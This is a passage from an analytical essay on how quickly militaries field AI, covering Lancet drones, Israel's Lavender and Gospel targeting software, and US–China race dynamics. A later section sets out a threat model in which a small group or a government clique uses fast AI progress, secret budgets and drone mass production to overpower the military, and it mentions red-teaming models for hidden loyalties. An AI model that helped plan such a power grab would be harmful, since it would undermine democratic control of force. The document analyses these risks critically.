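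He credits the Lancet with about 2,800 strikes by mid-2024, cites a Russian claim that 77.7 percent of them hit, and gives a price of $30,000 to $35,000 per drone. The targets often cost millions. But in the news report behind the first figure, 2,800 is the number of drones launched. If both that number and the Russian hit rate are right, about 2,180 drones hit something, at a cost of roughly $39,000 to $45,000 per hit.

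Not all of those hits would have destroyed a real weapon, since some Lancets may have struck decoys or caused repairable damage. The hit rate also depends on which launches Russia counted. Suppose operators launch 100 drones, lose 40 to jamming and crashes, and hit a target with 47 of the other 60. Counting only the 60 that reached the target area gives a hit rate of 78 percent, although only 47 percent of the launches succeeded. Russia keeps its failure rates secret, so outsiders cannot tell which launches it counted.

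The numbers also don't show how many Lancets used AI or whether AI made them more accurate. They don't measure the fielding delay either, because measuring it would require the dates of the first successful trial and of regular use.

Ruzic's cost comparison has a similar weakness. He divides the $30 million price of a Reaper drone by 100 destroyed targets and gets $300,000 per target, ten times the price of a munition that destroys one. He leaves out both the Reaper's missiles and the reconnaissance drones that find targets for the Lancet, and he assumes that every cheap munition works.

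Scarcity is only one possible explanation for Russia's quick changes. ZALA unveiled the Lancet in 2019, before the full-scale invasion and the toughest sanctions, and some versions use smuggled Nvidia computers. Ukraine adapts at least as fast with a great deal of foreign help. Both countries are fighting a war in which engineers hear about failures within days, which may also explain their speed. Ruzic calls his three models peacetime frameworks, but nearly all of his Russian evidence comes from that war.

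He also compares different kinds of work when he sets Western programmes of five to ten years against rivals' "adaptation cycles" of six to 18 months. The Western figure covers developing a new system, while much of the Russian evidence concerns improvements to an existing one. It would be fairer to compare the rivals' cycles with how quickly American engineers update a drone already in service.

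The Chinese model is the weakest part of the argument, because Ruzic infers it from exercises, policies and published theory. He cites *PLA Daily* articles on "dissipative warfare", which he reads as a plan to exploit the time that Western forces spend on human review. Yet the same newspaper increasingly insists that Chinese commanders must make the final decision. If the PLA follows that rule, it will also spend time on human review.

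### Israel's targeting software

Israel used AI to propose targets more than two years before the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that during the 11-day conflict of May 2021 a system produced 100 targets a day, half of which the military attacked. Before that, he said, the military had found about 50 a year in Gaza. In 2019 the military had set up a directorate to produce targets, and The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that development of the software had begun about a decade earlier.

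The Israeli military openly describes one program, Habsora or "the Gospel", as using automatic tools to produce targets quickly. Accounts of a second program, Lavender, are disputed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved wide use of the lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that 90 percent were correct. One officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each target.

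The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. No one outside the military has been able to inspect the software or the records of those reviews.

If Abraham's sources are right, the sample was large enough, since a random check of 300 names would measure an accuracy of 90 percent to within about three or four points. The problem was accepting the result, because an error rate of 10 percent would mean about 3,700 wrong names on a list of 37,000. A single check also could not show whether accuracy fell later, as officers changed the threshold for listing someone.

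Israel spent years preparing its targeting software before fielding it, but the war changed how people used it within weeks. On Abraham's account, human review weakened much faster than it has in Ukraine. The comparison is loose because Ukraine's pilots mostly steer individual drones, but it suggests that commanders who are willing to accept more mistakes can speed up approvals without better technology.

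### The four countries compared

The entries for China, Russia and Israel rely on much less evidence than those for the United States.

| | United States | China | Russia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order adoption | Pentagon leaders, but Congress controls the money and the services do most of the buying | Xi and the Central Military Commission; units can place small orders | The state, with makers and operators agreeing many changes directly | Military leaders, with intelligence units building some of their own software |
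| How failure is treated | Audits and hearings expose it, which makes officials cautious | Small trials can fail cheaply, but some units falsify records | Commanders tolerate it; failure rates are secret | The military disputes outside reports and publishes little |
| What is tested | Performance with typical users, though with fewer testers since 2025 | Mostly unknown; some exercises are box-ticking | Mainly performance in combat | Reportedly a sample of names for Lavender |
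| What combat teaches | How to find targets quickly, most recently in Iran | Only what officers learn from other countries' wars | How drones cope with jamming and other countermeasures | How to find targets quickly against enemies with weaker air power |

China's clearest advantage is central authority. Curriden (2023) counts as many as 120 visits by Xi to sites and events linked to military modernisation between 2012 and 2020. In July 2026, Xi called for wider military use of AI and autonomous systems, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026). But a leader's personal attention can speed up only a few programmes, as William Perry's did for the F-117. In Horowitz's terms, China can afford the financial cost of AI, but its ability to reorganise is unproven.

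Russia learns fastest about cheap drones because a capable enemy keeps defeating the ones it uses. That knowledge may not help Russia build a reliable targeting system for a large force. Israel and the United States have used such systems in major campaigns, which puts them ahead of China in demonstrated use. They have learned less about how the software performs when an equally capable opponent attacks their networks and feeds them false data.

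### How overestimating a rival causes haste

A government that overestimates how fast its rival is moving can rush even if the rival does nothing new. Suppose an American system needs five more years, the last 18 months of them for testing. If officials think China will field its equivalent in seven years, they can keep every test and expect to finish two years ahead. If they think China needs only three years, they will expect to finish two years behind with the testing and six months behind without it. Griffin's two estimates for China would therefore lead officials to opposite decisions about testing, even though China's real schedule would be the same.

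Haste in one country can then spread to another. If the United States announces an early date, Chinese planners may believe it and shorten their own tests, which American analysts would see as proof that the United States was right to hurry. Wang and colleagues found Chinese military scholars who warned that autonomous weapons could start an arms race and make a "hegemonic country" more willing to intervene abroad.

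In the late 1950s, American intelligence similarly expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and the United States hurried its own into service. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 had given analysts good reason to take Soviet rockets seriously, but they wrongly assumed that mass fielding would soon follow a successful demonstration. By September 1961 they had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

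Optimism about a technology can add to the error, because planners who believe it will soon be decisive are also likely to fear a rival's version too early. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* explains that American planners expect too much of their own new weapons in the short run because of wishful thinking, rivalry between the services and managers who exaggerate to win money. In 1966 the secretary of the army declared that engineers had solved all the major problems of missile defence. A year later the government announced Sentinel, a system to protect the country from China's future intercontinental missiles. Its successor, Safeguard, which was built to defend American missile silos against a Soviet attack, opened one site in 1975 and closed it within months. China did not deploy a missile that could reach the American mainland until the early 1980s.

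People who want reform have a reason to repeat the more alarming estimates. Griffin used his estimate to argue for quicker decisions at lower levels. Ruzic uses the Chinese model he inferred to support several changes, including cutting ethics reviews of battlefield trials from six months to 72 hours. These changes may be sensible for other reasons, but uncertain estimates of China's speed are weak support for a particular deadline.

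Underestimating China would also be dangerous, and a more accurate picture of its military would not necessarily make Washington slow down. Jones and colleagues stress the PLA's weaknesses, but they want the United States to exploit those weaknesses by building cheap underwater drones faster.

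## What slow or fast fielding means for AI risk

People who worry about AI disagree about whether slow fielding makes the world safer. Some value the delay because it gives people time to find faults and agree on rules before soldiers depend on AI in combat. Others fear that if technology speeds up while armed forces stay slow, a small group could overpower those forces. The history of fielding provides evidence about some of the assumptions on each side, but it can't settle the disagreement.

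### Time to find faults and agree on rules

Delay can protect people by giving testers more time to find out where a system fails, giving lawyers more time to review it, and letting a force learn from other countries' mistakes. If the technology improves in the meantime, troops may also get a more reliable version than the one first demonstrated.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI adoption to be slow even if nobody plans it that way. They call AI a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that many "speed limits" stand between a new AI capability and its economic impact. Companies have to build products around the capability, reorganise their work and comply with regulations. On this view, adoption would be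 slowest where mistakes do the most harm.

But extra time helps only if someone uses it. The Navy took years to declare the MQ-8C Fire Scout operational, and its main faults were still unfixed when it did. International agreements can also take longer to reach than weapons take to field. The United States dropped the first atomic bombs in 1945, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. If an agreement on military AI also took 23 years, militaries could complete two or three typical major programmes in succession before it was ready.

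### Why armed forces may be different

Kapoor and Narayanan made an exception for military AI, which they said has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". Sullivan (2026) attempts that analysis in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*. Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, argues that the pressures that slow AI down in civilian life are weaker in armed forces and sometimes speed it up.

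Pentagon leaders are ordering the military to adopt AI, whereas private firms mostly decide for themselves when to adopt it. Under the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, officials must review the funding of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities", so a commander who would rather wait could lose funding. Doctors, by contrast, prefer methods they trust, and a patient may sue them for relying on an unproven tool.

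Orders from senior officials have worked better for software than for equipment. Maven's users doubled in eight months, partly because the deputy secretary ordered the services to make it permanent. A deputy secretary also backed Replicator, but it delivered only hundreds of drones in about two years. Sullivan's claim that battlefield AI is in "a full sprint" fits software that people use at a desk, but autonomous drones still face most of the speed limits that Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

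Sullivan also argues that armed forces pass the consequences of failure on to others. One of his examples is the Pentagon's mid-2025 contracts with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic for competing models, worth up to $200 million each. He thinks no business would accept the likely losses. This comparison is weak because large companies also try out several suppliers at once, and the four contracts could cost at most $800 million, less than 0.1 percent of a defence budget of about $1 trillion.

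His argument about civilians is stronger. The law of armed conflict forbids a strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders judge this strike by strike, without adding up the harm from a whole campaign. If they accept two expected civilian deaths per strike, 100 lawful strikes could kill 200 civilians, and 5,000 could kill 10,000. Software that finds more lawful targets can therefore greatly increase civilian deaths even if it makes no mistakes. This happens only if the force has the weapons and permission to attack the extra targets. In Iran, American staff could apparently process far more targets than the military struck.

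Secrecy makes errors harder to correct. A judge may notice when a chatbot invents a legal case, but if targeting software picks the wrong house, the records may be classified and the people who could prove the mistake may be dead. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, which often happened because analysts saw what they expected to see.

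That figure also shows the harm that delay can do. Those mistakes happened before the current AI systems existed. If new software could halve the number of misidentifications, it would prevent about a quarter of such incidents, and each year of waiting would mean more deaths. But software that repeats analysts' assumptions faster would make things worse, and a force can find out which kind it has only by testing it against known answers.

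Sullivan wants legal requirements to apply while engineers are designing a system, and he wants reviews that can hold officials to account without exposing secrets. He does not propose slowing everything down. He doubts treaties will help, since even modest international efforts to limit military AI look "dead on arrival" to him. Steckler notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has urged countries more than once to outlaw weapons that can kill without human control.

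### When soldiers do not wait

A slow official process does not necessarily keep AI off the battlefield. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes four ways AI gets there, only one of which is a sanctioned programme such as Maven. Units also try out software in exercises, and soldiers adopt commercial tools without asking permission. In Ukraine, developers added features to Delta, an official system that combines data from drones, satellites and sensors, while units were using it in combat, and updates arrived in days.

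Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, contrasts this with laser-guided bombs in the Vietnam War and the Navy's first attempts to link ships' combat systems. Both worked years before they became central to operations. She argues that AI has moved from research to combat with unprecedented speed, and that the gap between what is possible and what doctrine covers has shrunk from years to months.

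Her claim holds for first use but is less convincing for integration. Maven had its first models in use within eight months, but it took about nine years to become routine in a major war. A unit that gets the software early can therefore be using it when most of the force has never practised with it. Kreps worries about this situation because allied units that set their software differently may react to the same data at different times. One may fire at once while the other waits for a person to check.

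The strongest objection to relying on delay to protect people is that soldiers may use a technology unofficially. Early in the full-scale war, Ukrainian soldiers coordinated through WhatsApp and Telegram because they were convenient. The messages leaked information about who was communicating, and a captured phone could reveal more. In September 2024 the government banned Telegram on official devices. If an army takes two years to approve a chatbot, some of its soldiers will probably use an unapproved one that the army hasn't checked. Kreps therefore wants commanders to supply secure tools for common tasks. GenAI.mil does this for unclassified office work.

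She also uses an older disaster to show why training matters. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed, but the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Aegis had been at sea since 1983, so rushed fielding does not explain the mistake. Further practice with confusing information would have helped more than further years of development.

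Kreps proposes that military services agree on what operators may do at each level of a model's confidence. At high confidence, operators could act immediately. At medium confidence, a person would have to review the evidence, and at low confidence, the unit would collect more. But a model's confidence may not match its accuracy, so the thresholds depend on how well the model has been tested. If it identifies 100 vehicles with 95 percent confidence in each, about five identifications should be wrong. In unfamiliar terrain, it might report the same confidence and get 30 wrong, and a rule that allowed immediate action would then be dangerous.

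Her proposal for records is easier to carry out. Every AI recommendation would include the time, the model's version, the threshold and the supporting evidence. Investigators could then work out which version made an error, even if the force changed its model every month.

### How a small group could gain a large lead

Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, has a larger version of this worry. His *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage* combines two common predictions. One is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up research, including AI research, so that technology advances faster and faster. The other is that the government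 and military will be very slow to adopt the resulting technology.

Suppose technology advances k times as fast as before, and the military takes D years to field it. By the time the equipment arrives, the frontier has moved on by

G = k × D

years of progress, measured at the old pace. A five-year delay at ten times the old pace therefore leaves the military 50 years behind. Davidson's own example uses a pace of 30 times and a delay of three years, which gives 90 years, or roughly a century.

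| Pace of progress | Fielding delay | Years behind, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 5 years | 5 |
| 10 times as fast | 5 years | 50 |
| 30 times as fast | 3 years | 90 |
| 30 times as fast | 1 year | 30 |
| 30 times as fast | 5 months, as for the MRAP once Gates had ordered it | 12.5 |

The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on its military. Davidson reasons that a private company, or a clique inside the government that bypasses normal purchasing, could defeat that military with a hundredth of the money, or $10 billion, if its technology were 30 to 100 years more advanced. Legitimate buyers would not take the opportunity, because only the military has the authority to buy weapons, and its procedures are slow.

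Davidson suggests three remedies. The military could buy and integrate new technology far faster during an intelligence explosion, probably by automating procurement. Governments could hold back rapid technical progress until military procurement is both very fast and safe. They could also watch more closely for anyone secretly building weapons. He acknowledges that the first is counterintuitive for many people in AI safety, whose instinct is to delay military AI.

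Others besides Davidson assume rapid progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Microsoft's chief executive has set a goal of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, quotes that goal alongside a warning from Kapoor and Narayanan that AI could slow science down. Researchers might keep using a wrong theory for longer if AI let them make good predictions with it.

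Pruet and colleagues consider what would happen if, from 2030, AI made submarine-detection technology advance ten times as fast. By 2040 it would have reached the point otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deployed, detection technology would already be about 50 years beyond what the Navy could have expected by the end of that submarine's life.

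Davidson's formula overstates the gap if progress speeds up gradually. If the pace rose steadily from normal to ten times normal over five years, it would average 5.5 times normal, and the military would be 27.5 years behind instead of 50.

The small group also needs time to turn its discoveries into weapons. If it takes d years, its lead over the military is

L = k × (D − d).

If research runs at ten times the old pace, a group that fields new weapons in two years is three years ahead of a military that takes five, which equals 30 years of progress at the old pace. If the group also takes five years, it has no lead, however fast research goes. The argument therefore depends on whether a secret group can build, test and learn to use weapons much faster than a military can.

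### Production and secrecy

An AI research team can do much of its work inside a data centre. Pruet and colleagues point out that progress used to need large numbers of people, which gave rivals some warning. They ask whether AI could make important discoveries while outsiders see very little. If it can, Davidson is right that research may be hard to monitor.

Production is harder to hide. If the group spent its whole $10 billion on armed drones at $10,000 each, it would need to make a million of them. Ukraine's drone industry works on that scale, but it took years to build and relies on hundreds of companies. A private firm trying to match it would need factories, explosives, batteries and thousands of workers or robots. If someone noticed, police or soldiers could close the factories before the drones were ready.

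Davidson's own advice to other countries supports this objection. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion*, he recommends that countries such as Britain and Japan build factories, robots and batteries, because these become more valuable when combined with powerful AI. If physical production still gives a country influence during an intelligence explosion, a small group with little productive capacity is at a disadvantage.

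A clique inside a government would have fewer problems. It could use existing factories, order staff to keep quiet and hide $10 billion in a secret budget. Such secrecy has worked on a modest scale in the United States. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, and the Air Force did not acknowledge it until 1988. Senior officials approved that programme, but a few of them could in principle misuse the same secrecy.

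Cyberattacks avoid the production problem because copying software requires no factory. They could disable communications or supplies, but holding territory would still take people or machines on the ground.

### What a lead could achieve

If technology advanced at ten times the old pace, a group that fielded it two years before the military would have a lead equal to 20 years of progress at the old pace. The largest benefit might come from using AI to command forces rather than from any single weapon. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, told Luisa Rodriguez that armies are divided into squads, platoons and companies largely because of the limits of human thinking. No commander could give separate orders to 10,000 soldiers. AI that could direct 10,000 drones individually would let a small staff do what now takes a long chain of officers.

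Such a force might find its opponents first and strike before they could respond. It could send a thousand drones at $10,000 each for about the price of one modern tank. But defenders can adapt with simple measures, as both armies in Ukraine have done by hanging nets over roads. Technology leads have also been a poor guide to who wins a war. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to achieve its aims. But those opponents had outside help, and the United States was trying to support a friendly government as well as destroy an army. A group that wanted only to seize a capital would have an easier task.

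Davidson's $10 billion figure is hard to accept as an estimate, because no known rule converts a lead measured in years into a ratio of spending. The military's current budget also understates what the group would face, because the United States still has the ships, aircraft and missiles it bought in earlier decades.

Nuclear weapons are the most important part of that existing arsenal. A state with old tanks and aircraft could still destroy its attacker's cities, as long as some of its nuclear missiles survived a first strike. For this reason, Davidson tells middle powers that have nuclear weapons to keep them. To help their missiles survive, the United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely partly on submarines that enemies cannot find.

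Better detection would weaken this protection, but an attacker would have to find almost every submarine at about the same time, because any that survived could still launch their missiles. Suppose ten are at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. To raise it to 95 percent, the attacker would need a 99.5 percent chance against each submarine.

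Existing nuclear weapons are much less useful against a coup by the domestic clique in Davidson's argument than against a foreign state. A government cannot threaten to bomb its own capital, and the people who control the weapons may be among the plotters.

Fear of a sudden lead can be dangerous even if nobody achieves one. According to Pruet and colleagues, a weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits of its rival's AI grow gradually, but it has a reason to attack first if it expects AI to give the rival decisive power abruptly. Davidson's first remedy could increase the risk of such an attack, because a military that suddenly fielded new weapons every few months would alarm its rivals as well as deter plotters.

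Monitoring data centres and weapons production looks like the safest of his three remedies, since it helps whether progress is fast or slow. The monitoring would also have to cover the government's own secret programmes, because they have the best chance of success.

### Which delays leaders can remove

Militaries under pressure to field a technology faster are likely to cut rules and safety checks first, whether or not these cause most of the delay, because they can be cut quickly. An official can waive a review in a day, while doubling an engine factory's output takes much longer. Leaders can also shorten a training course, but the soldiers who complete it will have had less practice.

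Recent American policy fits this pattern. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes Hegseth's methods for acquiring frontier technology as "faster but riskier". Since 2025 the Pentagon has cut its testing office, created a board to waive requirements and set a 30-day deadline for adopting new models. Factories, spare parts and training courses have changed much more slowly.

Cutting a safety check may not speed up fielding. Suppose a drone needs six months of testing, and the factory needs 18 months to build enough drones for the first units. If testing and production start together, the units wait 18 months with or without the tests. Skipping the tests would save money and staff time, but the drones would arrive with more undiscovered faults.

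Officials have a much stronger reason to skip testing when the tool is software. If the supplier can install it in a week and testing takes two months, waiving the tests brings it into use about two months earlier. The temptation to skip them is therefore greatest for software such as tools that generate target lists, whose errors are also the hardest for users to see.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that the evaluation of general-purpose AI models for national security is heading for a "race to the bottom". It argues that these models should meet the same risk thresholds as other safety-critical systems. But an arms race can also lead people to invest in safety. As the paper notes, American nuclear researchers devised the first frameworks for analysing risk at the height of the Cold War.

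The difference may exist because an accident with a nuclear weapon would probably hurt the country that owned it, while mistakes by targeting software often hurt foreign civilians, as Sullivan's account of passing harm on to others would predict. Officials may therefore take more care to preserve checks that protect their own side than checks that protect other people.

Militaries sometimes keep important checks even when they speed up fielding. The Pentagon tested the MRAP realistically in wartime, and the new board cannot waive the operational tests that the law requires. Some of the rules that leaders do remove are unnecessary, such as a second security review that repeats the first.

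Ruzic argues for making such reforms before a major war, because a force that has to adapt while fighting may field systems that nobody has validated. The timing makes sense, since officials can separate useful checks from useless ones more carefully in peacetime. But his plan would also drastically shorten ethics reviews, which shows that peacetime reformers can target safeguards too.

Steckler would spend more on test sites and on red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. He also wants clear minimum standards and wants people to remain responsible for the use of force. He warns that carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines could make governments more willing to start a conflict, because fewer of their own soldiers would be at risk. Better testing would not remove that danger, because reliable weapons might make governments even more willing to start one.

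### Using AI to speed up fielding

AI might also shorten the fielding delay without anyone removing a safeguard. Much of the work between demonstration and use consists of writing code, code fixes, test cases, requirements, contracts and security documents, all of which language models can draft.

In 2026 Pentagon staff were using AI agents on GenAI.mil, and Pentagon programmers received rules for AI-assisted development. This doesn't show how many months AI has saved on any weapon. Pruet and colleagues suggest that organisations may still be using AI the way early factory owners used electricity, without reorganising work around it.

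Software testing offers better grounds for optimism. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been finding weaknesses in software for years, at a scale no human team could match. Attackers could use the same tools, but defenders gained more from them, partly because they had deeper access to the systems. Military testers could have a similar advantage with AI, but only if suppliers disclosed more about their models than the Air Force says they do now.

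Tests written by AI can share the mistakes of software written by AI. Suppose a program has 100 faults, and separately written tests would catch 90 of them. If 20 of the faults come from misreading the requirement, and the same model misreads it again when it writes the tests, the tests will miss all 20. If they still catch 90 percent of the other 80, 28 faults will remain instead of 10. Testers can reduce this problem by having people, or a different model, write some tests directly from the users' needs.

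If AI helps programmers write software faster, the delay can also move to the people who approve it. Suppose security staff can review 20 new versions of software a month, and AI raises the number submitted from 20 to 40. The backlog then grows by 20 a month. After a year it reaches 240 versions, and a new one has to wait 12 months for review. The staff could use AI to read faster, but an official still has to accept responsibility for the risk, and may not want to sign after reading only a summary.

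Automating procurement itself, as Davidson proposes, would also create a risk that someone could tamper with the AI so that it secretly favoured one company or faction, which might help the small group he fears. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, describes a possible test in which a red team tries to build secret loyalties into a model and a second team tries to find them. It also covers rules that militaries could agree on before they buy such systems, including that AI should follow the law and that no single person should control all of it.

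AI that only writes can do little to speed up several stages of fielding. Congress still has to act on a budget request, even if AI drafts it in an hour. A drone with AI-written software still has to make test flights, although good simulators could replace some of them. AI can help design a factory or run its robots, but somebody has to install the machines and obtain the materials. It can tutor drone pilots, but they will still need hours of practice.

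AI also does little to make an organisation agree on what it wants. The US Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 to replace push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run. It tried out a six-event version in 2017 and made it official in 2022. Problems continued, Congress became involved, and the Army introduced another version in June 2025. Steckler points out that this took twelve years even though the Army did not have to invent a weapon or build a factory.
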